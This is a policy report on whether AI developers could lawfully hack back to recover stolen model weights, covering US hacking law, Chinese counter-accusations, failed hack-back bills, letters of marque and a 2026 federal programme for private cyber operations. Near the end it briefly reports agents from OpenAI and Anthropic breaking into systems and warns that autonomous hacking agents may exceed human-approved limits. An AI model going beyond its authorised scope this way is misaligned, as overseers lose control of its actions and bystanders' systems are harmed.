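In November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to American chips in data centers abroad. NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole* reported that China's Foreign Ministry again promised "necessary steps". Beijing has good reason to worry more about such measures than about accusations. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from about six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing access.

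### Chinese firms accuse the United States

Chinese security companies also publish attributions, which Chinese officials and state media use to answer American ones. On August 26, 2026, the US Justice Department and the FBI announced that they had seized internet domains from two hacking platforms with a court's permission. They attributed the platforms to QTFY, which they called a Chinese state-sponsored group. The NSA (2026) joined the FBI in a public warning about the group.

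China replied to the US statement within a day. *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026), an article in the party-run newspaper Global Times, quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesman who said the statement lacked evidence. The spokesman also complained that Washington had never responded to China's claim, made public by its security ministry in October 2025, that the NSA had broken into the National Time Service Center.

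In the same article, the Chinese security company 360 says it has identified 60 foreign hacking groups. It also says it helped trace attacks on the 2025 Asian Winter Games in Harbin to an NSA unit. An unnamed expert says that a hacking group called NightEagle comes from the United States and targets Chinese companies in semiconductors, AI and large language models. One victim had its emails stolen for nearly a year. Two other Chinese firms, Antiy and QiAnXin, have also publicly blamed American hackers.

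These claims may well be true, since the NSA's job includes spying abroad and Chinese AI companies are an obvious target. But Feng gives readers no way to check them, and an anonymous expert in a party newspaper is a weak source. Even if they are false, they matter here because Chinese officials may believe them. If officials already think that American spies are inside their AI companies, they could easily take a US developer's search for its weights as more American spying.

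### What goes unreported

Public attributions are a poor sample of what hackers do. *A tale of two cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2021) found that security firms' threat reports systematically underrepresent attacks on civil society, such as campaigners and journalists. This is probably because firms investigate and write about intrusions that worry customers who can pay, and most activists can't. National loyalty probably distorts the record too, since American and Chinese firms seldom expose their own countries' operations.

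Political scientist Florian Egloff separates working out who is responsible for a hack from deciding to say so in public. Going public is a political act, and a government or company may keep quiet even when it is very confident that it has identified the culprit. The published cases therefore can't reliably show how often states retaliate, because companies that expected serious trouble from a foreign government may have said nothing.

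### Has naming alone led to retaliation?

In the cases here, a company's accusation by itself brought denials, complaints about double standards and counter-accusations. None shows China responding to a company's report with force or a destructive cyberattack. The clearest official reprisal in the APT1 story, the suspension of the working group, followed US criminal charges, not Mandiant's report 15 months earlier. Beijing's threats in 2026 were likewise about sanctions and restrictions. In October it did propose restricting or banning exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. But Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* reported that the Commerce Ministry cited national security and that an analyst saw the proposal as a response to Western rules on key technologies. Neither the ministry nor the analyst linked it to the accusations.

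A possible exception dates from January 2026, when news reports claimed that China had told domestic companies to stop using security software from US and Israeli firms. If the reports are right, those firms lost business in China, and some of them regularly name Chinese hackers. However, a government that fears foreign spying has good reason to remove foreign security software whether or not the maker publishes reports, because the software has access to almost everything on a network. The order would be evidence of retaliation only if it singled out the firms that had made accusations.

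Commercial pressure of this kind would be a weak deterrent for frontier developers that sell little in China, such as Anthropic, which already bars users there. But if a developer had hacked back before naming anyone, its best evidence might be logs from a staging server or files from the rival company's network, and publishing them would reveal the break-in. Beijing could then respond to an actual intrusion into a Chinese network, using what the developer published as proof.

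## Does US law let a company hack back, and should it?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 makes it a federal crime for an American company to break into someone else's computer, even if it is only following its own stolen files. Prosecutors seem never to have used the law against a company for hacking back. In *Delegating Hacking Back*, a 2026 Columbia law note, Stener found no federal case, and Hoffman and Levite knew of none in 2019. Lawyers and politicians have argued for more than a decade over whether to relax the ban.

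### What the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids

Two offenses in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would cover most hack-back: intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and obtaining information from it, and damaging a computer without authorization, for example by sending it a command that deletes files. The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* defines damage as "any impairment to the integrity or availability of data", which includes deleting stolen weights or altering some of them. The definition does not depend on who owns the data, so a developer that wipes a stolen copy of its own model has still damaged the thief's computer.

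The law also covers computers abroad if their use affects American commerce or communications. A staging server that has received a terabyte of data from a US network almost certainly qualifies. Attempts and conspiracies are also crimes, so a security team that tried and failed to break in could face charges, along with any executives who agreed to the plan.

The text of the law makes no exception for victims who hack back. In its manual on computer crime, the Justice Department warns companies that hacking back may be illegal "regardless of the motive". The warning appears in Rosenzweig, Bucci and Inserra's *Next Steps for U.S. Cybersecurity in the Trump Administration* (2017), a report from the conservative Heritage Foundation.

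Victims of hack-back can also sue. They generally need losses of at least $5,000 in a year, but these can include the cost of investigating the break-in. The small business that owned the staging server could therefore sue the developer for searching it, even though the search changed nothing on it.

The CFAA exempts "lawfully authorized" investigative, protective or intelligence activity by US intelligence agencies and by federal, state and local law enforcement. The FBI can therefore enter a hacker's server even though the victim can't. Some lawyers argue that this exemption could also cover a company if an agency asked it to act. Stewart Baker, a former NSA official and early proponent of this reading, conceded that it would let a company go to the Alameda County sheriff instead of the Justice Department.

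Stener finds support for the idea in two recent cases, but neither supports it strongly. In the first, a federal court in Puerto Rico dismissed a broadcaster's hacking claim against two companies, DISH Network and NagraStar, because search warrants covered what they had done alongside federal agents. An appeals court affirmed the dismissal in December 2025. In the second, WhatsApp sued the Israeli spyware maker NSO Group over the hacking of about 1,400 devices. NSO invoked the exemption, but the court found that it had not made even an initial showing that the exemption applied. NSO has appealed against a judgment of about $168 million. Because the first case concerned a search under warrants in US territory and NSO lost the second, a developer that relied on them to break into a foreign network would be taking a large risk.

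### What the 2015 Act permits

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 mainly so that companies could share information about threats without fear of lawsuits. According to the law firm Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*, it also authorizes them to operate defensive measures. The U.S. Code (2021) defines a defensive measure as any action or technique that detects, prevents or mitigates a known or suspected threat to an information system. But the definition excludes anything that destroys, substantially harms or provides unauthorized access to someone else's system. In effect, the Act permits active defense only within the company's own network.

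The 2015 Act is also temporary. It lapsed in September 2025, and Congress has since revived it for a few months at a time. Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) reports that the latest extension, part of a government funding bill, ends on December 11, 2026. The House has passed a defense bill that would extend the Act through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November. If the Act lapsed again, a developer could still set decoys and read its own logs, because the CFAA doesn't forbid a company from using its own computers, but it would lose legal protection for sharing what it found.

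### The five steps under federal law

| Step | Status | Maximum prison term for a first offense |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decoys and tracing on the company's own network | Lawful | None |
| 2. Beacon in a stolen file | Doubtful | As for step 3, if a court treats the beacon as unauthorized access |
| 3. Entering the staging server | Criminal without the owner's consent | One year, or five if the company sought commercial advantage or obtained information worth more than $5,000 |
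| 4. Searching the rival company's network | Criminal | As for step 3 |
| 5. Deleting or corrupting the copies | Criminal | Ten years if losses reach $5,000 in a year or the damage affects ten or more computers |

It is unclear whether beacons are legal. A prosecutor could call it access when the developer's code runs on the thief's machine, although the thief opens the file himself and the developer never logs in to anything. Rosenzweig and colleagues add that beacons may break state wiretap laws, some of which require the consent of both parties to a communication, which a hacker is unlikely to give.

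The booby trap that wipes a thief's computer is harder to defend legally. A developer could argue that the thief moved the code onto that computer. But the developer would have written the code to do damage, and the 2015 Act does not protect measures that destroy other people's systems.

Step 3 is lawful if the small business agrees to let the team look at its server, because the access is then authorized. The owner may refuse or be unreachable, but a phone call is often quicker than finding a way in. At step 4, the owner is the suspected thief and will not consent. A developer that searched a competitor's network would also have trouble denying that it sought commercial advantage, so the longer sentence would apply.

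### The law where the server stands

Congress can exempt a company only from American law. If the staging server were in Germany, the developer's engineers would also risk prosecution under section 202a of the German criminal code, which provides up to three years in prison for unlawfully obtaining data that is specially protected against access. Rosenzweig and colleagues conclude that an American company that hacks back into a foreign computer will almost certainly break the law of the country where that computer is located. They also relay anecdotal reports that German companies use such methods anyway.

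The danger of prosecution is greatest in friendly countries. A German or Japanese prosecutor could ask the US for evidence or for the extradition of the engineers, and the US might well agree, since it wants the same help against hackers who attack American companies. The US would not extradite an American to China for hacking back, but China could retaliate against a company's property there and could presumably arrest any of the engineers who traveled to the country.

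Rosenzweig and colleagues want the US government to promise to shield authorized defenders from foreign prosecution, but they admit that this may be of little use to a company with a presence abroad. Frontier developers have offices in many countries, and their lawyers would have to tell each engineer which countries were no longer safe to visit.

### The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act

Tom Graves, a Republican congressman from Georgia, made the most serious attempt to change US law when he introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act in 2017 and again in 2019. He compared it to a neighborhood watch. According to Stener, the bill would have let the victim of a "persistent unauthorized intrusion" enter the attacker's computer to identify the attacker, disrupt continuing unauthorized activity, or watch the attacker's behavior to improve its own defenses.

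The company would first have had to notify a cyber task force led by the FBI. The notice would have had to describe the breach, name the target, and explain how the company would preserve evidence and avoid damaging intermediary computers. The company would then have had to wait for the FBI to acknowledge the notice, but not to approve the plan. It could have asked the FBI to review the plan in advance, and the FBI could have prioritized such requests according to its resources.

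The bill would have given an AI developer only limited help. In the theft described earlier, the intruders came once and left after about two hours, which may not count as persistent. The bill also defined an attacker as the source of the intrusion, so a rival company that had bought the weights from criminals would arguably not be an attacker, and step 4 would then have remained a crime. The staging server belonged to a bystander, and the bill called for defenders to take "extreme caution" around such machines.

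It is less clear whether the bill would have allowed step 5. Recovering stolen property was not among the bill's three purposes. But Hoffman and Levite describe the bill as ruling out the intentional destruction of "others' data", and a developer could have argued that the weights were still its own.

The bill never got out of committee, and Stener gives three reasons. Critics doubted that most companies could identify an attacker correctly, and the bill reserved hack-back for "qualified defenders" without defining the term. Officials feared diplomatic trouble. The bill also gave companies immunity only from criminal charges under the CFAA, which left them open to civil suits and perhaps to charges under other laws. A 2021 Senate bill would only have ordered the Department of Homeland Security to study the idea.

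### The case for permission

Supporters of hacking back point first to the government's limited capacity. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, told a House committee in 2024 that even if all of the bureau's cyber staff worked only on China, hackers backed by China would outnumber them at least 50 to 1. This argument is strong for a dental practice that has lost its patient files but weaker for a frontier developer. The FBI would probably give top priority to a rival state's theft of a leading model, even without a formal commitment to protect model weights. The staff shortage would also affect any scheme that depends on the FBI to read notices and review plans.

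A second argument is that a company could act within hours instead of weeks if it didn't have to wait for law enforcement. But copying weights takes hours too, and in the example the rival company had its copy before the developer noticed the theft. Speed is more valuable at step 3, where the intruders may soon wipe the staging server's logs. That is a reason to look at the server quickly, with the owner's consent if possible, but it does little to justify deleting files in the rival's network days later.

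Supporters also expect hack-back to make attacks harder and riskier, which might persuade some hackers to pick easier targets. It might deter a criminal who steals weights to sell them, though probably not a determined state. But to seriously disrupt an attacker, a company would have to break something, which most of the serious proposals forbid. Looking around a hacker's server does the hacker little harm unless the authorities act on what the company finds, as Rosenzweig and colleagues recognize.

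### The case against

The most common objection is that companies will hit the wrong target, because hackers can use anonymizing services such as Tor to hide where they are. Graves's bill would have required "a high degree of confidence" in the attacker's identity. But its first purpose was to let companies identify attackers, so a company would have needed to largely know who the attacker was before it could investigate. A better reply is to let companies gather evidence and leave any punishment to the government. A mistake would still harm a stranger whose system was broken into, but the harm would be smaller because the stranger usually would not lose any data.

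Hacking back is most likely to harm the owners of staging servers, and the Justice Department's manual gives this as a reason not to do it. Hoffman and Levite would require companies to carry insurance against harm to outsiders, and they expect insurers to refuse to cover reckless firms. Insurance can compensate a small business for a ruined server, but it is a weak remedy if the server runs a hospital's appointments.

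Hack-back could also interfere with investigations. The FBI or the NSA may already be watching the server that the company breaks into, and a clumsy entry would warn the hackers. Requiring the company to notify an agency first would help only if the agency read the notice in time and was willing to tell the company to stay away, and that warning may reveal a secret operation. The Graves bill required the FBI to acknowledge a notice, but an automatic reply might have met that requirement. Requiring approval in advance would solve more of the problem, but companies could not act as quickly as supporters want.

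Hoffman and Levite list another objection, that corporations might abuse hack-back for competitive advantage. This objection is especially strong for AI. A developer that searched a rival's network for its own weights would come across the rival's research, and its engineers could not forget what they had read. Proponents can answer by limiting the purpose of a search and requiring outside review, but both would be hard to enforce because only the searchers would know what they had seen.

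The most serious objection is escalation. Keith Alexander, a former head of the NSA, has argued that private hacking could, at its most extreme, start wars. Rob Joyce, a cybersecurity adviser in the first Trump administration, said that even narrow permission would leave "unqualified actors bringing risk to themselves, their targets, and their governments". Supporters reply that companies can limit themselves to observation and withdraw once they see signs that a state is involved. How often states escalate is an empirical question, but the objection doesn't depend on escalation being common, because a company would decide whether to take the risk and the whole country would bear the consequences if it guessed wrong. Companies also know less than the government about how a foreign state is likely to react.

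These objections apply much more strongly to steps 4 and 5 than to a beacon, which is why several writers have looked for a compromise.

### Three compromises

Hoffman and Levite proposed an experiment in which the Justice Department would announce when it would not prosecute companies for defending themselves, watch what happened and adjust the rules. Companies would need qualified staff, approval from top management, a plan for accidents and decent basic security, and they would have to notify law enforcement. They could trace and disrupt an attack but could not harm the attacker or take revenge. The main attraction is that a trial would produce some of the missing data on how well active defense works. However, companies couldn't rely on the policy for long. Hoffman and Levite acknowledge that a new administration could change the department's enforcement priorities, and that those priorities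 would not bind state prosecutors. They suggest temporary regulations, backed by Congress, as a firmer version.

Rosenzweig and colleagues modeled their proposal on private security guards. The Department of Homeland Security would certify firms that could show technical skill and knowledge of the legal limits, and only those firms could use beacons or gather intelligence in criminal forums. The firms would have no right to "return fire". Rosenzweig and colleagues also suggest allowing a trap that locks a thief's computer when he takes the data, which is not entirely consistent with that limit. Without the trap, their proposal is the easiest of the three to defend, because a beacon rarely harms a bystander and would give a foreign government less to complain about than a break-in would.

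Stener goes further, proposing that the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security supervise a small industry of contractors with security clearances, who would hack back for victims who pay them. The agency would assign the work, approve each operation and review it afterwards. She argues that the CFAA's exemption for law enforcement already allows this, so Congress would not have to amend the law. Her plan resembles the August 2026 programme, in which vetted companies, under federal control, hack foreign criminal groups.

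Stener's proposal, written with ransomware in mind, would require a contractor to stop at once and hand the case to the government if it discovered that a state was behind an attack. That rule is sensible for criminal gangs, but it would often take effect too late when model weights are stolen. The contractor might follow the trail from the staging server into the rival company and learn only there that an intelligence service had ordered the theft. By then it would already have broken into a network that the foreign state cared about.

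Federal supervision also makes it harder for the US government to deny responsibility for the intrusion. Sam Parker, a legal scholar whom Stener quotes, says it would take "tortured logic" to call hack-back an authorized law enforcement activity at home and then tell the rest of the world that the FBI had no control over it.

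## What would letters of marque and the August 2026 programme let companies do?

Governments used to issue letters of marque commissioning private ships to attack foreigners, and some members of Congress want to issue them to hackers. Under President Trump's August 2026 programme, companies would instead hack foreign criminal groups under contract, and federal officials would direct them and approve each operation. The programme gives an AI developer no right to go after its stolen weights itself, but another company might be able to do so for the US government.

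### The historical letter of marque

A letter of marque was a government commission that allowed a private party to attack or seize foreign targets. It grew out of the medieval letter of reprisal, which closely resembled hack-back. A merchant whom foreigners had robbed and who could get no justice in their courts could ask his own ruler for permission to seize goods from the robbers' countrymen, up to the value of his loss. Later governments issued letters of marque mainly in wartime, to shipowners who hunted enemy merchant ships for profit, which would have been piracy without the letter. People called these ships and their crews privateers.

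Governments controlled privateers with courts and bonds. A privateer had to bring a captured ship before a prize court, which decided whether it was a lawful target. If it was, the ship and cargo were sold, and the privateer's owners and crew shared the proceeds. If it wasn't, the court could return the ship to its owner and award damages. The privateer's owners also had to post a bond before sailing. In the War of 1812, Congress set the bond at $5,000, or $10,000 for a privateer with more than 150 men, as security for any damage the privateer did in breach of its instructions.

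These controls are hard to apply to stolen weights. A captured ship could wait in harbor while the court heard the case, but a deleted file is gone before a judge can review the decision to delete it. The developer also has nothing to recover, because it still has its own copy.

In the Paris Declaration of 1856, the main European powers agreed to abolish privateering, and most other seafaring states later joined them. The United States did not join because it had a small navy and wanted to keep the option of using privateers unless the other powers agreed to stop seizing private property at sea altogether. It gave up privateering in practice, and appears to have issued no letters of marque since the War of 1812. But the Constitution still gives Congress the power to grant them, and the United States never promised not to use it.

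### Bills in Congress

David Schweikert, a Republican congressman from Arizona, introduced H.R. 4988 in August 2025. It would let the president issue letters of marque commissioning private parties to seize people and property abroad. The targets would be individuals or foreign governments that the president judges to be part of a cybercrime enterprise responsible for an act of aggression against the United States. The president would also set the size of the bond that letter holders must post. The bill does not appear to exempt them from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, so a holder might have to persuade a court that the letter itself made the hacking lawful.

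In July 2026, members of both chambers introduced a Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act, as S. 5000 and H.R. 9697. Immunity is the best reason to go through Congress, because Congress can change the federal hacking law and override state laws, which a president cannot do by memorandum.

H.R. 6309 instead covers how the US government formally designates foreign cyber threats. It could still affect private hackers, because an official list of threats would be an obvious place for them to look for targets.

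None of these bills appears to have become law by late November 2026. Any bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its term on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### From the March strategy to the August memorandum

Without waiting for Congress, the administration promised in its cyber strategy of March 6, 2026 to "unleash the private sector by creating incentives to identify and disrupt adversary networks", as quoted in Paul, Weiss' *White House Establishes Program to Allow Private Sector to Engage in Certain*. According to Cooper, Chertoff and Pillay (2026), in *Trump Admin Cyber Strategy Centers Private Sector in Offensive Cyber Operations*, the adversaries included "sophisticated military, intelligence, and criminal" ones.

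Companies were interested but unsure what the government wanted. Defense One (2026) reported in April that many federal contractors supported the effort but were still asking where offense ends and defense begins. In June the law firm Venable was leading an industry coalition that hoped to shape the legal rules, according to PYMNTS's *New Coalition Targets Legal Framework for Public-Private Cyber Operations* (2026).

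The memorandum Trump signed on August 12 is narrower than the March strategy because it covers only criminal groups. It also does not give victims permission to hack back, although earlier statements had suggested that it might, according to *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* (Chertoff, 2026). The most likely participants are now defense and intelligence contractors and small firms that specialize in offensive hacking.

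### What the memorandum authorizes

The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* requires the National Coordination Center, a federal body that fights organized crime, to create and manage the programme. Two executive directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security, oversee it.

Participating companies could carry out two kinds of operation. The first is cyber surveillance, in which a company secretly enters a system without the owner's permission, mainly to collect information. Steps 3 and 4 of active defense, entering the staging server and searching the rival company's network, would fit this definition. Some manipulation or temporary disruption of the system is also allowed, if the spying requires it and the company does not intend to make the system less usable.

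A cyber effects operation manipulates, disrupts, degrades or destroys systems or data. This includes step 5, the deletion or corruption of stolen weights. The definition applies equally to deleting one file and attacking an entire data center, so the written approval for each operation would have to set the limits.

The federal government controls the work at several points:

- A company must sign a contract with the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security, pass vetting and face a review at least once a year.
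- It may act only on behalf of the government and under its supervision.
- The executive directors must review each proposed operation, coordinate with each other, and give written approval and direction before the company does anything.
- The procedures must include checks with the State Department, the military, the intelligence agencies and others, so that operations do not collide.

The rule on written approval leaves no room for a company to break in first and ask afterwards.

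A company must also stop, limit the damage and notify the center if it finds it has gone beyond what the directors approved. The memorandum gives the example of unintentionally targeting a system that an American person or company controls, even one outside the United States. This could come up often when someone steals weights, because many of the largest cloud services are American. If the staging server turned out to be in an American company's data center in Frankfurt, it would be simpler to ask that company for the logs or get a court order.

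The two departments may require a bond or escrow of at least $1 million, which the company loses if it breaks its contract. Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) describes the bond as compulsory, but the memorandum leaves the choice to the departments. Unlike the bonds of 1812, the money is not reserved for people the company harms, so a small business whose server the company wrecked might get nothing from it. Losing $1 million would also matter little to a large defense contractor.

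The directors may not approve an operation that would produce "Critical Outcomes", meaning one that would probably kill or seriously injure someone, or that international law would probably class as a use of force or an armed attack. Chertoff thinks this limit is probably meant to stop private operations from contributing to escalation with foreign adversaries. But it would rarely prevent an operation against stolen weights. Deleting a model injures nobody, and few lawyers would call it a use of force. A company could wipe years of a foreign firm's research along with the stolen file and still stay below the limit. The limit also binds only the two directors, so the president could order a more serious operation through the military.

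### When is a criminal group part of a state?

The memorandum allows operations against any foreign group that commits cyber-enabled crime against the US government, Americans or American interests. It excludes groups that are an institutional part of a foreign government or are "wholly operated" under a foreign government's direction. Officials are to assume that a group is in neither category unless clear intelligence shows otherwise.

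This rule makes it easiest to approve operations against the groups that analysts understand least. Suppose US analysts think there is a 60 percent chance that a foreign government runs a group, but they lack clear intelligence. Under the programme, the group counts as criminal. If officials approved operations against ten such groups, they should expect about six to hit part of a foreign state. Officials can still refuse. Under the memorandum, they must weigh other US government interests, and the State Department would presumably object to some targets. But because the group is presumed criminal, the burden falls on whoever wants to stop the operation.

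The rule probably exists to avoid delay. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that working out whether a group is criminal or state-backed could take months, by which time the chance to act may have passed. The presumption saves much of that time but raises the risk of hacking a government by mistake.

### Three kinds of weight thief

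The memorandum deals mainly with fraud and does not mention AI or model weights. It doesn't define cyber-enabled crime, but Baker McKenzie's *United States President Authorizes Private Sector Cyber Operations Program* (2026) lists economic espionage as a common example, alongside ransomware and phishing. Stealing a frontier model would presumably qualify. Whether the programme could pursue the thief would then depend on who it was.

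| Thief | Could the programme target it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal gang | Yes | The gang may already have sold a copy |
| Contractor that also serves a state | Yes, unless clear intelligence shows that the state wholly runs it | The state may take the operation as an attack on itself |
| State agency | No, if clear intelligence identifies it | Without that intelligence, officials are to assume the group is criminal |

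**If a criminal gang stole the weights**, a participating company could get approval to search the gang's servers and delete the weights. It is less clear whether the company could enter the staging server, which belongs to a small business that has committed no crime, because the procedures must ensure that operations target only criminal groups. Officials could argue that the gang is still the target when a company enters a machine the gang is using. Approval to act against the buyer, a rival AI company, would be harder to get. The buyer could count as a criminal group if it ordered the theft, but officials would need to stretch the term if it only bought the file afterwards. The programme might then let companies delete the gang's copy but not the buyer's copy, which matters most.

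Suppose a hacking firm works four days a week for its country's security ministry and sells stolen data on the fifth. The firm is not part of the ministry, and the ministry does not wholly run it. The programme could therefore target the firm even if American intelligence knew all about the arrangement. The definition depends on who runs the group, not on who ordered a particular theft, so the firm would arguably remain a lawful target even if it had stolen the weights for the ministry.

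Firms and gangs like this are common. DiMolfetta (2026) notes in *The Russian hurdle in Trump's new offensive cyber program* that criminal hackers in Russia are difficult to distinguish from the government. CSIS adds that hackers in China's cyber industry often commit crimes on the side for money. CSIS also claims that the memorandum expressly forbids operations against state-associated groups, but the prohibition in the text is narrower. A group can have close ties to a state without being part of it or wholly under its direction.

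Participating companies may not hack a state intelligence service that steals model weights once clear intelligence identifies it as the thief, even if it steals for money, as CSIS reports that North Korean state hackers do. But an intelligence service would normally hide behind rented servers and a front company, and in the first days after a theft the developer and the government may know only the address of one server. The presumption would then let a participating company break into that server.

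A company might discover inside the network that it was dealing with a government. Stener's proposal for federally supervised hack-back would require a contractor to stop at once in that situation. The memorandum has no equally explicit rule. A company must stop if it exceeds the limits of its approval, so whether it had to stop here would depend on whether the approval excluded state systems. The directors should write that exclusion into every approval, which would be easy to do.

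The broad definition of a target creates another risk. If officials regarded the distillation that Anthropic complains of as cyber-enabled crime, they could conceivably treat some of China's largest technology companies as criminal groups. Nothing suggests that they plan to, but the text does not clearly prevent it.

### How a developer could take part without hacking anyone

The memorandum allows participating companies to sign commercial agreements with other private firms and receive threat information from them. The firms must have collected this information during their normal business. Participating companies can then use it to propose operations.

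After the theft described earlier, a developer could use this arrangement without leaving its own network. Its security team would record the staging server's address, the time of the transfer, the amount of data and the stolen file's unique fingerprint from its own logs. It would give these to a participating company under an agreement that the company would have to disclose to the National Coordination Center. The company would then draft a proposal to search the staging server. If the two directors approved it in writing, the company would search the server for the fingerprint and find out where the file went next. It would need approval to continue into the rival company's network.

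A developer couldn't easily use the arrangement to launder the results of its own hack-back, since breaking into a server abroad is not part of its normal business. But it could strongly influence which targets the participating company proposed. The developer would have the best evidence of the theft and a strong commercial interest in the result, and the government might have little other evidence. Someone in the approval process would need to ask whether a proposal against a foreign AI company was a response to a crime or a way to hurt a competitor.

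The developer would take on some legal risk as well. Chertoff notes that the memorandum gives firms that share information no extra protection from lawsuits. They could rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 only as long as Congress keeps extending it. Cooley advises any firm considering such an agreement to find out how its data and name could end up in a federal operation. A foreign government that learned of the agreement might see little difference between supplying a target's address and breaking in.

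The memorandum does not exclude frontier developers from joining the programme as participating companies. But applicants need a record of successful cyber operations, and a developer with offices and customers around the world would have more to lose than a specialist contractor.

### The case for the programme

The administration's main argument is the scale of cybercrime. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* reports that American consumers lost more than $20.8 billion to it in 2025, and attributes the success of criminal networks to outdated rules and poor coordination. Losses on that scale are a good reason to try something new against scammers, but they have less to do with the theft of model weights, which would involve few victims and a huge loss for each one.

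CSIS argues more generally that companies could help an overstretched US government, since some large ones own vast infrastructure and know as much about hackers as many intelligence agencies do. The programme could also bring in small firms that the government's rigid contracting system has shut out. CSIS suggests starting with a pilot project, such as seizing criminals' cryptocurrency wallets. This would be a sensible start, because cryptocurrency is much more like a ship's cargo than model weights are. Seizing it deprives the thief of it, and officials can return it if they make a mistake.

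Supporters also think that the courts are too slow. Steptoe's *Private Sector Hackers* argues that judges probably lack the speed and technical knowledge needed to approve operations. It describes a 2020 case in which a Virginia court authorized a technology company to disrupt TrickBot, a botnet that criminals could rent. According to Steptoe, the company coordinated with US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, and the takedown eliminated 94 percent of the botnet's servers. The case partly undermines the argument, since a court order and a military command achieved this without a new programme. But it took a large company and a prominent target to bring the court and the military together, and most gangs will never get that much attention.

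### The case against

Most of the published criticism comes from lawyers, and much of it is about liability. The administration relies on the law enforcement exemption in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but Cooley thinks it is unclear how far this extends to a private company acting for the government. A participating company that was sued might have to argue the point in court. The memorandum contains no promise to cover the company's losses and does not address the laws of the countries where the servers are.

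A company would be in the weakest position if its operation went beyond what was approved. Chertoff cites a recent Supreme Court decision involving the contractor Fluor, under which contractors cannot claim the government's immunity for conduct the government did not specifically order or authorize. Weinstein, Podair and Saini (2026) raise the same concern in *Immunity May Not Protect Gov't-Backed Cyber Operators*. Such a rule gives companies a strong reason to be careful, but it may also keep the most careful ones away. In *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, Bailey expects that executives at companies large enough to make a difference won't accept ill-defined legal and operational risks. If he is right, the programme will attract firms with less to lose, which would defeat the purpose of the vetting.

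CSIS wants Congress to give participants blanket legal protection for an initial period and reconsider after a year. This would bring in more companies, but it would also weaken their incentive to stay within the approved limits. A narrower law that protected only actions the directors had approved in writing would be better.

AI agents make those limits harder to keep. Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack* warns that autonomous hacking tools will quickly outpace human oversight and may exceed what officials approved. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents make this worry realistic. Two directors can approve a plan in writing, but an agent that chooses its own route through a network may not follow it. Chertoff adds that an agent that bypassed its limits would by definition be acting outside government supervision, so the company could be liable for whatever it did.

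Other companies could suffer too. Cooley notes that a hosting provider might not know a federal operation was running through its systems until something broke. A security firm investigating a break-in at a foreign client might also discover that the intruder was a participating company, and would then have to decide what to tell the client.

Critics also expect retaliation. Crowell & Moring predicts stronger responses from adversaries, who may now see private firms as combatants instead of victims. CSIS reports that companies fear for their employees' safety, particularly if the administration asks the companies to target Mexican drug cartels. It recommends that the Justice Department and the FBI prepare plans to protect those employees. No operation under the programme has become public, so these are still predictions, but they could deter companies from taking part even without proof.

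There is little evidence that other states are already responding. Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability* notes that Beijing revised its law on mobilizing civilians for national defense 16 days after the memorandum, for the first time since 2010, and calls this a similar move. Sixteen days is very little time to write and pass a major law, so the revision was almost certainly under way before Trump signed the memorandum. The more serious diplomatic problem is that Washington cannot easily disown operations it controls.

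### Has the programme started?

The two departments had until October 11, 2026 to write the operating procedures, and the directors can't approve any operation without them. Four days after the deadline, *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the administration was still preparing the programme and had not settled how to pay or protect companies.

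A limited search of news coverage up to late November found no report that the departments had issued the procedures or that any company had joined. This is only weak evidence that neither has happened. The memorandum does not require the departments to publish the procedures, parts of which must follow a classified annex, and a company that had joined might keep its participation secret to avoid warning its targets.

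Changes at the White House may have slowed the programme. In November the administration removed Sean Cairncross as national cyber director. Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is filling in, and that Trump has nominated Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to take over. On November 25 the White House announced it would move its cyber teams under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. The Homeland Security Council helps write the programme's procedures, so the move could eventually speed up the work.

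The executive directors must report to the White House on the programme's status within 180 days of the memorandum, by February 8, 2027. They do not have to make the report public.

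## What is the US doctrine of defend forward, and where do companies fit in it?

Defend forward is the US military's doctrine of disrupting hostile cyber activity at its source, including in foreign networks. The August 2026 programme uses companies only against criminal groups, but the Pentagon has said publicly since 2018 that it will act against states. An AI developer that pursued its stolen model weights into a foreign network would be doing what foreign officials already expect from the US government.

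The Department of Defense (2018) announced the doctrine in the public summary of its cyber strategy: "We will defend forward to disrupt or halt malicious cyber activity at its source". The doctrine included activity below the level of armed conflict, which covers almost all hacking. The department named China and Russia as its main concerns and complained that China kept taking sensitive information from American companies and public bodies. War on the Rocks' *Defending Forward* points out that the department's 2015 strategy had only told its forces to "be prepared to defend" the country.

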